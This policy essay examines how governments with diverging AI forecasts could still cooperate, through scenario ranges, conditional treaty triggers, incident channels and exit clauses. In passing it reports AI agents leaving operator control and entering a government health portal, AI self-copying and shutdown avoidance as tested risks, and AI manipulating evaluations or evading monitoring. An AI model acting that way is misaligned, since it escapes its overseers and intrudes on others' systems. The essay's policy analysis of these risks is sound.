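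Readers also misread the words used for probabilities. The IPCC gives these terms fixed meanings: "likely" means at least a 66 percent chance, and "unlikely" means at most 33 percent. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who has advised the IPCC on its language, had earlier tested such terms with colleagues in a study published in 2014, which covered 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Ordinary readers took the terms to mean something closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, readers came closer to the official meaning, told the terms apart better and agreed more across languages.

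In two other studies, Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did, and varied more among themselves. Budescu advised letting IPCC authors print a range next to each term, narrowed where the data allow, such as "Likely (65%-75%)". He thought this would help communication across cultures and languages.

These readers were members of the public, and a climate negotiator would know that the IPCC defines its terms. But the OECD paper gives no number for "plausible". If people in 24 countries misread words that have official definitions, officials in London, Beijing and Brasília will probably attach quite different probabilities to a word that has none.

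### How scenarios affect planners

Only one of the experiments most relevant to shared ranges included officials. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops at three American transport agencies: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Federal and state planners, members of the military, and executives from shipping and freight companies judged proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. The agencies planned to use the results in their long-range planning, according to *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016).

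At the state department and the port, each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read their scenario, discussed it with their group, and answered the same questions again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had judged the investments, and answered a third time.

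After reading a single scenario, experts at the port changed 71 percent of their judgements, and the changes tended to suit the scenario they had read. Where the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable, and where it had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. In both workshops, the experts who started out most certain changed only about 36 percent of their judgements, roughly half the rate among less certain colleagues at the state department.

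Seeing every scenario had no consistent effect on confidence. Average confidence at the port was 81.1 percent before the workshop and 81.4 percent after. At the state department, 55 percent of judgements changed, but the experts as a group were about as confident as before. Phadnis and colleagues did not test whether the experts came to agree. The state department totals don't suggest that they did, because "yes" recommendations fell from 80 to 73 percent of the total, which is closer to an even split. The experts might still have come to agree on which investments to reject.

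Scenarios had a clearer effect on preferences for flexibility. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding each of 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside without choosing any. After they worked through several scenarios, the share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 percent to 50, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 percent to 23. Shared scenarios may therefore bring governments closer on the form of an agreement, such as one they can revise, even if the scenarios do little to bring their forecasts together.

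The agencies wanted every participant's advice, so the workshops had no control group, and some of the changes may have come from a day's discussion or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Participants were not accountable for their recommendations, which left them freer to change position than a diplomat with instructions from a capital. If the results do carry over, it matters a great deal which scenario an official spends time on. A British department that prepared only for Take-Off and another that prepared only for Slow Burn could end up further apart than when they started, although both used the same official set.

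### Eight weeks of argument

A long and careful discussion might bring people together even if a list of futures does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff of the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

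For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over the project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The gap narrowed by about five points, nearly all of it from the change in the worried group. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, saying that policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

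Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The researchers also asked participants to look for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5 percent, from 22.7 points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in most AI abilities, which governments argue about most, would narrow it even less.

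The worried participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics tended to reason from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from what happened to less intelligent species after more intelligent ones arrived. This supports Fisher and Severini's view that the split rests on beliefs that no current test can settle.

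*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, in *Risk Analysis*) has limits as a guide to diplomacy. None of the participants took part as an official, the researchers chose them because they disagreed, and the question concerned catastrophe over 77 years rather than AI's abilities in 2030. The study also predates nearly everything that governments now cite as evidence. The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said would move them, so it would be worth asking the same people again. Still, governments will probably be harder to bring together than these participants, who had no national interests to defend and spent far more time on the subject than most ministers can.

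More encouragingly, both groups in the study expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. If officials behave similarly, an assessment may have more influence when a trusted ally publicly changes its estimate than when the assessment first appears. Some sceptics also thought that even a 1 percent risk was high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that most of humanity would die. For losses that large, both probabilities are above the break-even point, so people can agree on a measure without agreeing on the forecast.

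### Whether forecasts are converging

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND and found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Markets and computing models now centre on the 2030s, earlier than the 2047 in Grace's latest survey of researchers. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus once put AGI about 50 years away, but by 2025 they put it about five years away.

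Forecasts can move earlier without moving closer together. If Government A's expected date moves from 2032 to 2028 and B's from 2060 to 2056, they are still 28 years apart. Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions of AGI explain part of the disagreement among forecasters, but that a lot remains when forecasters have the same definitions and information. People with similar training in the same organisation, using the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

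There is narrower evidence that some answers are getting closer. Grace's surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which respondents expect much later than machines being able to do every task. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 and the date for tasks from 2060 to 2047, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69. But this gap is between two questions put to the same profession, so it would be a stretch to infer that sceptics and enthusiasts now agree more.

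Checking past forecasts is another way to bring people's expectations closer, because anyone who gave a number can find out how wrong it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

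Given this record, B should raise its low estimate a lot if it relied on superforecasters, and A should push its dates back a little if it relied on company leaders. Todd found that what those leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Both changes would narrow the gap between the two governments' estimates.

The forecasting record is less one-sided than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for specific tests with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Forecasters therefore predicted most abilities fairly well a year ahead, but badly underestimated hacking, the field that caused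 governments the most trouble in 2026.

Someone who holds the normal-technology view could accept all these scores without changing their expectations, because the scores mostly measure what models can do. The revenue figure is harder to dismiss because it reflects how much people and firms use AI, but high spending on AI does not establish that output or jobs have changed much. Todd's scores should therefore make forecasts of AI's abilities converge sooner than forecasts of its effects.

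Officials have also changed their minds, as Beijing did over Mythos, but apparently more because of particular models and warnings from company heads than because of scenarios. No government seems to have said publicly that an international assessment changed its estimate of how fast AI will progress.

### What governments have done with the assessments

Governments that nominated members of the safety report's advisory panel can cite the report at home, and two have left a fairly clear record of how they did so.

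On a web page updated in June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources repeats the safety report's three possible paths for AI up to 2030. It concludes that this uncertainty shows a further need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt "appropriate risk management practices". Almost any forecast would support that conclusion. The department does not say which practices are appropriate, and the answer depends heavily on which path it thinks likely. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm that summarised the same report for its clients, listed the OECD's four scenarios and also did not indicate which to plan for.

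Britain uses scenarios mainly to coordinate its own departments. The Government Office for Science cites the safety report as evidence of what AI can do, and wants its own scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for planning across government. It says departments have often used its previous scenarios, but doesn't describe any policy that changed as a result.

Ministers with opposite priorities can both quote its findings. One is that AI is expected to become the main source of continued growth in British productivity, which helps a minister who wants to speed up adoption. Another is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm unless the government intervenes, which helps a minister who wants binding rules. Both findings can be true, and choosing between policies depends on how much weight each deserves.

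The House of Lords was debating superintelligence on the day the safety report appeared in February 2026. One member said that AI companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges and asked when the government would regulate. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, the government replied that it recognised the pace of AI development, would rely on existing regulators and would legislate "where necessary". In April another member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

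The question was about the upper end of the range, but the answer described AI in terms that fit the middle or lower end. Neither side had to dispute the range to make its case. Britain had done more than any other country to produce the safety report, so its response is a good test of whether endorsing a range changes policy. Endorsing the range did not change British policy for at least several months.

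Comparing countries gives the same impression. The EU has a binding AI law, India has decided it doesn't need one, and China plans for rapid adoption. All three nominated members of the advisory panel. Their policies are older than the second report, so they can't show its effects, but a document that fits all three approaches puts little pressure on any of them. No two governments seem to have publicly quoted the same page of the report against each other. That may be because neither the report nor the governments that support it have tied any obligation to its scenarios.

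### The case for leaving out probabilities

The best argument for unweighted ranges is that nobody knows the probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. But it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the other three sides. The one-in-three figure alone doesn't show that half the die is unseen.

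In a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn proposes reporting both belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die, belief is one in six and plausibility is four in six. The difference between them measures ignorance. Policymakers could get most of the benefit by also asking experts how strong the evidence is that something will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

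This could make Governments A and B look much less opposed. Suppose each considers 90 percent of the question of acceleration to be unknown. Of the remaining 10 points, A assigns 4 for acceleration and 6 against, while B assigns 0.2 for and 9.8 against. If each counts only the evidence it has, A's probability is 40 percent and B's is 2 percent, as before. But if plausibility also includes the unknown share, acceleration is 94 percent plausible to A and about 90 percent plausible to B. They would agree that they know very little and that acceleration could well happen. If instead both considered none of the question unknown, plausibility would be 40 percent and 2 percent, and the disagreement would be as deep as it looks. A list that calls acceleration plausible does not show whether governments share this uncertainty or disagree that deeply.

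Lohn's method is harder to use when money is involved, because a wide gap between belief and plausibility would justify almost any decision. It is better for finding out what two governments disagree about than for deciding what they should do.

Unweighted ranges also attract broader support. If the safety report's contributors had needed to agree on one figure, some would probably have left, and a government that disliked the figure could have rejected the whole report, including its evidence on what AI can already do. An average could also have matched no one's view. For example, the median estimates of the two groups in the 2023 collaboration average about 10 percent, which is 80 times the median sceptic's estimate and half the median worried participant's.

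Sarma and colleagues add that planners often manage without agreed probabilities. American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 because the consequences would be severe, without waiting for consensus on how likely either is. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts the same way, to choose which futures to prepare for. This works well for a single government, which can order its own agencies to make plans, but less well for a treaty, because each government will ask whether the danger is likely enough to justify what it would give up.

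### The charge that ranges hide disagreement

Critics can argue that unweighted ranges hide disagreements until governments have to set terms. If A and B have both endorsed the four scenarios, they may begin negotiations believing that they broadly agree. They then have to decide how capable a model must be before inspectors may examine it, how much each side will pay and how long a pause would last. B, with its estimate of 2 percent, will want a high threshold and will want to pay little. A may conclude that B is negotiating in bad faith, since B had accepted that acceleration was plausible. If they had exchanged figures at the start, A would have known that it needed to offer a payment or look for different terms.

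The US-China dialogue has followed a similar course, although it did not begin with a scenario range. The two governments agreed quickly on wording, but by mid-November they had not announced a threshold for using their incident channel.

Delay can be useful if expectations converge in the meantime, and governments that have started to talk may build institutions they will need later. But waiting is risky because, as the example with Bayes' rule showed, strong evidence can widen the gap between governments' expectations before narrowing it, and they may have to settle terms when the gap is widest.

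The OECD scenarios also can't be scored, since almost any result between a plateau and superintelligence will fit one of them. Superforecasters gave numbers, so Todd could show that they had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Without scores, the OECD assessment can't build up a record that would persuade a doubtful government to trust the next one.

Some forecasters do publish probabilities for their scenarios. The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* describes three paths for AI over the next 36 months and, in its August 2026 update, gave a plateau a 5 percent chance. The institute tracks developments partly with AI tools, and human experts review the results. It doesn't need governments' support, so it can publish a figure that many of them would dispute.

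An international assessment could take a middle course and print each contributor's probabilities anonymously, without averaging them. Readers would see how far the experts disagree, both the sceptics and the worried could sign, and later editions could show whether the answers had changed. Hobbs and colleagues could have published something similar from their nine interviews. Dieckmann's results suggest that governments would pick the experts whose views suited them best. A government that did so would still have put a number on its expectation, and others could ask what evidence would change it.

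## Agreements that do not need shared expectations

If government A thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years and government B thinks the chance is 5 percent, they could still sign a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act only if a stated event, the trigger, occurs. The agreement could require almost nothing of them until transformative AI looks close. Both can sign, A because it expects to need the protection and B because it expects never to have to act.

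### How a trigger can replace a forecast

In the earlier treaty model, each government pays 1 on joining and avoids a loss of 10 if transformative AI arrives. Suppose instead that both governments pay only after the trigger fires. Some of the loss may be unavoidable by then, so let *e* be the share that acting after the trigger still avoids, and let *p* be a government's probability that the trigger fires. Joining is then worth *p* × (*e* × 10 − 1).

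A low *p* makes this figure smaller but can't turn a gain into a loss. A and B will both join if acting after the trigger still averts more than a tenth of the harm (*e* > 0.1). If it averts half, A expects to gain 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2 and B expects to gain 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2.

A prefers the original treaty to a conditional commitment, even though the smallest payment that would bring B in lowers the treaty's value to A from 4 to 3.5. But that payment gives both sides a reason to misstate their forecasts, and a conditional commitment mostly doesn't. Doubters and believers sign the same terms, so B gains nothing by posing as a doubter and A has no reason to hide its fears.

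Someone has to monitor for the trigger, though, and that costs money even if the trigger never occurs. If monitoring costs each government 0.1, joining is worthwhile only if *p* × (*e* × 10 − 1) is more than 0.1. A then needs *e* to be above 0.12 and B needs it to be above 0.3. Between those values A joins and B refuses, so their different forecasts again prevent an agreement. A can narrow this gap cheaply by paying for both governments' monitoring, which lowers B's threshold to 0.1 and raises A's only to 0.14. Giving B inspectors and testing equipment would also help it build a rival system less than giving it chips would.

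| Terms, if action after the trigger averts half the harm | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original treaty, in force from the start | 4 | −0.5 |
| Conditional commitment, free monitoring | 2 | 0.2 |
| Monitoring costs each government 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| A pays for both governments' monitoring | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Each pays 0.1, and there is a 15 percent chance of a false alarm | 1.75 | −0.05 |

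Triggers help governments whose forecasts differ, but they do not help much when the governments' interests conflict, as when each wants to win a race. If each expects a prize of 9 from racing and must give it up when the trigger fires, joining is worth *p* × (*e* × 10 − 9 − 1). This is zero at best, and that only if action after the trigger averts all the harm. With a prize of 6, both would join only if *e* were above 0.7.

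### What became of the if-then proposal

AI companies tried conditional commitments before governments did. In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed "if-then commitments". For example, if a company found that a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it would delay releasing or developing the model until safeguards against misuse were ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies of this kind, and 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risks.

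Some of these triggers have been met. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies acted on uncertainty, without having established that their models were dangerous.

The more demanding half of the promise, to delay, did not last as well. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to hold back training whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. Each company had bound only itself, so keeping its word meant falling behind.

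Governments never turned the proposal into an agreement among themselves. At Seoul, more than two dozen of them committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit, but that summit ended without any. The idea survives mainly as a disclosure requirement. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their thresholds and safeguards but lets the companies choose them.

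### The argument over yardsticks

Under a conditional commitment, the parties argue about what to measure instead of about the future. In the last weeks of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had that argument publicly, and their dispute is the best evidence so far of how hard it would be for governments.

Companies first pretrain a large model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, they then reward it for good answers to problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Perplexity is exp(loss). A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces of text.

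In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, though they still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

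Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss because loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

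Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game, because a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. If only pretraining had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

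A limit on loss would miss some progress, and Ivanov estimates how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, leading laboratories that stayed at one perplexity limit for two years would still make about one year's worth of progress at the current pace, with a range of eight to 18 months. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the closed models of the leading laboratories, especially once companies could improve only the later stages of training.

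The main alternative, limiting the computing power used in training, has a similar defect. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on the most capable models mostly assume that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods. Perplexity at least reflects improvements in efficiency, which a count of operations does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who prefers perplexity for that reason.

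Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also calls for more attention to AI's share of the work of building new models and to whether monitoring is improving. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures for AI's share of the company's research, its oversight of its agents and its use of computing power. These measures are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder for an outsider to check. Anyone with access to a pretrained model can calculate its loss on an agreed set of texts, but careful people could disagree about what share of a research project AI performed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke,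 2026) describes this as a general trade-off between how accurately a condition captures risk and how easily governments can verify it.

Pachocki and Kaplan did not agree on a measure, even though they want to avoid much the same danger and each has complete access to his own company's data. Two rival governments would have less information and more suspicion, since either might choose the measure that would stop the other first. However, the exchange moved quickly and centered on figures that others could examine. Data from existing models can narrow a dispute over whether loss tracks ability, but not one over what AI will do in 2035.

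Whether a trigger is met can also depend on small choices of wording, such as the success rate it specifies. In February 2026, the trigger "AI can complete an eight-hour task" would have been met at the 50 percent success rate behind METR's headline figure, but probably not at 80 percent.

### Late triggers and false alarms

A trigger that fires too late lowers *e*. Suppose the danger follows the trigger by up to 24 months, with every delay equally likely. If governments need nine months to put their response into effect, they avert the harm only when the delay is longer than that, so *e* is 15/24, or about 0.63. If they need 18 months, *e* falls to 0.25. A would still join, but B would not, because it needs an *e* of 0.3 when it pays for its own monitoring.

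Preparation can make the agreement worthwhile for B again. If each government spent another 0.1 in advance on training inspectors and agreeing what they may see, and this cut the response time from 18 months to nine, B's expected result would improve from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of about 0.06. A sceptical government can therefore have good reason to pay for preparations it expects never to use, as long as they are cheap. B would refuse any standing cost above 0.45, even if the response averted all the harm.

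Governments can also set the trigger lower. Suppose they thought serious danger began when AI could complete software tasks of 400 hours. If task length kept doubling about every 4.6 months, the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, a trigger at 100 hours would give them about nine months' notice, and a trigger at 50 hours about 14 months. Faster progress would shorten both.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for early triggers of this kind. She once led a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. She thinks governments should negotiate when to slow down, rather than how fast AI may advance, because they will never agree on the speed. Her warning signs include rapid growth in the AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations,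 and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Specified development steps would slow or pause if these signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards.

Early triggers fire more often for systems that turn out to be harmless, and false alarms matter far more to B than to A. With monitoring at 0.1 and *e* at 0.5, B expects to gain only 0.1, so a more than 10 percent chance of a false alarm that loses it 1 would deter B. A expects to gain 1.9 and would accept almost any rate of false alarms. If the governments disagree about which alarms are false, they will repeat their original argument about AI progress during an emergency.

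A two-stage response reduces the problem. The trigger could first oblige governments only to meet, share results and run further tests, and require the expensive measures only if the tests confirmed the danger. If the first stage meant a loss of perhaps 0.1, B's expected loss from a 15 percent chance of a false alarm would be 0.015 instead of 0.15, and B would still expect a gain. The extra stage takes time, so this design works best when the trigger is set low.

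Sarma and colleagues recommend a related device, reassessment triggers, for governments planning on their own. Planners who had assumed a long timeline would have to revisit that assumption if AI could complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. They would not have to commit to any particular policy. An international version would demand little of governments, and when a trigger was met, a sceptical government would at least have to explain why it was still sceptical.

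### Hidden results and the incident channel

A government could also hide that its own trigger has been met. Suppose hiding a result for a year gives it a head start worth 3 units. If other governments have an even chance of finding out, only a penalty above 6 units makes honesty the better choice. If they would find out nine times in ten, a penalty of about 3.4 is enough. Wagman sets the same aim, that cheating should be detectable enough and punished heavily enough for compliance to be rational. Better detection is probably more promising than larger penalties, because nobody can easily impose a large penalty on the United States or China.

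The two countries have one conditional commitment on AI. Under the incident channel they announced at the September summit, if a serious AI incident happens, one side tells the other. The governments don't have to agree about AGI, or about anything beyond the next few days, to find this useful. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, and said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move towards more transparency.

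The commitment still had no published trigger in mid-November. Stan (2026) noted at the time, in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, that the White House's account of the summit does not define an incident. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, or a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

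The governments may have agreed on criteria privately, or may want to keep their discretion. Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and a precise public threshold would be a step in that direction, since other countries could ask to have it applied to them. But vague criteria leave the channel with little force, because the government that has an embarrassing incident also decides whether it was serious.

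Whether the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal was a serious incident depends on the definition. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records about individual patients, so nobody would have had to report the incident if "serious" means proven harm. It would clearly count, though, if the term covers an AI system leaving its operator's control and entering another country's government systems.

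Public health offers a model for writing such a definition. After China hid early cases of the lung disease SARS, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. A government that detects an outbreak has to ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to limits on trade or travel. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. The organization can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, which makes it harder to hide an outbreak by not reporting it.

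A government can answer all four questions without predicting a pandemic. Equivalent questions for AI might be whether a system acted outside the limits its operator set, whether it reached systems in another country, whether the operator failed to notice, and whether the same model is in wide use. Independent researchers could report such incidents, as unofficial sources do for disease outbreaks. Transluce did this in the case of the two American agencies' websites.

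Some governments still conceal outbreaks despite the health rules, because reporting them can damage the economy. When India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused its goods, and by some estimates it lost close to $2 billion. A government that reports an AI incident may likewise expose its companies to lawsuits, bans and foreign demands for access. It also cannot report what its companies have not disclosed, and companies can be slow to disclose, as in the Medicare case. An international trigger will therefore work only as well as each country's own reporting rules.

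### Measures worth taking in every scenario

Some cooperation needs neither a forecast nor a trigger, because its benefits exceed its costs whether or not transformative AI arrives. Suppose a joint measure costs each government 0.3, brings ordinary benefits of 0.4, and averts a further loss of 2 if transformative AI arrives. Its expected net benefit is 1.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and would be 0.1 even for a government that thought transformative AI impossible.

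Countries can move to newer encryption together without saying when they expect a quantum computer or a superintelligence to arrive. They gain by doing so because a secure connection needs the same method at both ends. In 2024, the US standards agency published its first standards for encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 gave governments another reason to replace old systems.

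Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting policies on this principle. They would keep investing in innovation whatever timeline planners believe in, adjust safety and security measures as AI abilities develop, and change labour policy in response to observed effects on jobs and productivity. They also argue that preparing for a harder scenario often produces tools that work in easier ones, while the reverse is less often true. For instance, a team that can investigate a runaway AI agent can also investigate ordinary hackers.

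However, these are the measures governments have most reason to take on their own, so an agreement adds less to them. They also exclude measures that require large sacrifices and are useful only on a short timeline, such as a pause in training, which is why Clark came to think them insufficient if powerful AI was near. They are better seen as a minimum. B has no objection to them, but A would be unwise to spend years negotiating them while putting off the more difficult subjects.

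### The same measure for different reasons

Governments can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these incompletely theorized agreements. For example, some people may want to protect an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because it keeps an ecosystem stable or might one day yield a medicine. They can pass a law together without settling which reason is right.

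Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. Some researchers worried about harms that AI was already causing, and others about far more powerful systems to come. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies that served both, while keeping their own views about what mattered most. Governments that expect different futures are in a similar position, except that they also compete with each other.

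The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions depends very little on shared expectations of AI progress. According to AsiaOne, Bessent announced it in an interview in which he also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Each side could still want a person to approve a major attack, whether it feared accidents, loss of control over its own forces, or the other side's machines.

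More ambitious proposals rely on the same logic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting work towards superintelligence because they fear nobody could control it. They argue that a halt would also guard against mass unemployment, misuse and a destabilising arms race, so governments that don't share their main worry might still support it. In the treaty model, B would lose 0.5 by joining if it counted only the danger of transformative AI. If it also valued protecting jobs or having a less tense rivalry at 0.6, it would join and gain 0.1.

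Agreements of this kind are fragile in cases their wording does not cover. An automated missile defence may have only seconds to fire, too little time for a person to decide. A government that wanted human approval to prevent accidental wars might exempt defensive weapons, while one that feared losing control of its machines might not. Without a shared reason for the rule, the two governments have no basis for settling the dispute. B may also leave if its own reason disappears, for example because the job losses turn out to be small, even though A's reason has not changed.

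Wagman proposes a middle course in which Washington and Beijing need only agree on preventing catastrophe. She does not expect them to agree soon on privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve, but neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps to make biological weapons. This gives them a shared, though narrow, reason for an agreement, which negotiators could refer back to when a rule was unclear. B would still have to accept that such a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is near.

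### Review and exit clauses

A doubtful government may also accept terms that it can revisit. If the original treaty's cost and A's and B's probabilities were spread evenly over five years, a one-year version would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8 to A and 0.01 × 10 − 0.2 = −0.1 to B. B's forecast would be the same, but its expected loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A could cover that loss with a small payment each year, so B could not collect five years' money up front and leave after one.

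Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets out criteria for ending the agreement altogether. Their exit provisions mostly deal with members that want to leave early. This gap matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because limiting AI also means giving up large benefits, and governments will want to know how they would get them back.

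Finke considers a treaty among NATO members and China that caps the computing power used in training, and recommends that it start with a fixed period in which the members set up a new organisation. After that period, the organisation would specify when development could safely go further. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so that members would have time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty began building one. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, a little over a quarter have notice periods that short.

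Fixed periods and withdrawal clauses both have weaknesses. Everyone can see when a fixed period ends, but developers could spend it preparing to surge on the day it expires. Governments may also have no replacement ready, as happened when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 after its one permitted extension. Withdrawal clauses cause disputes, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

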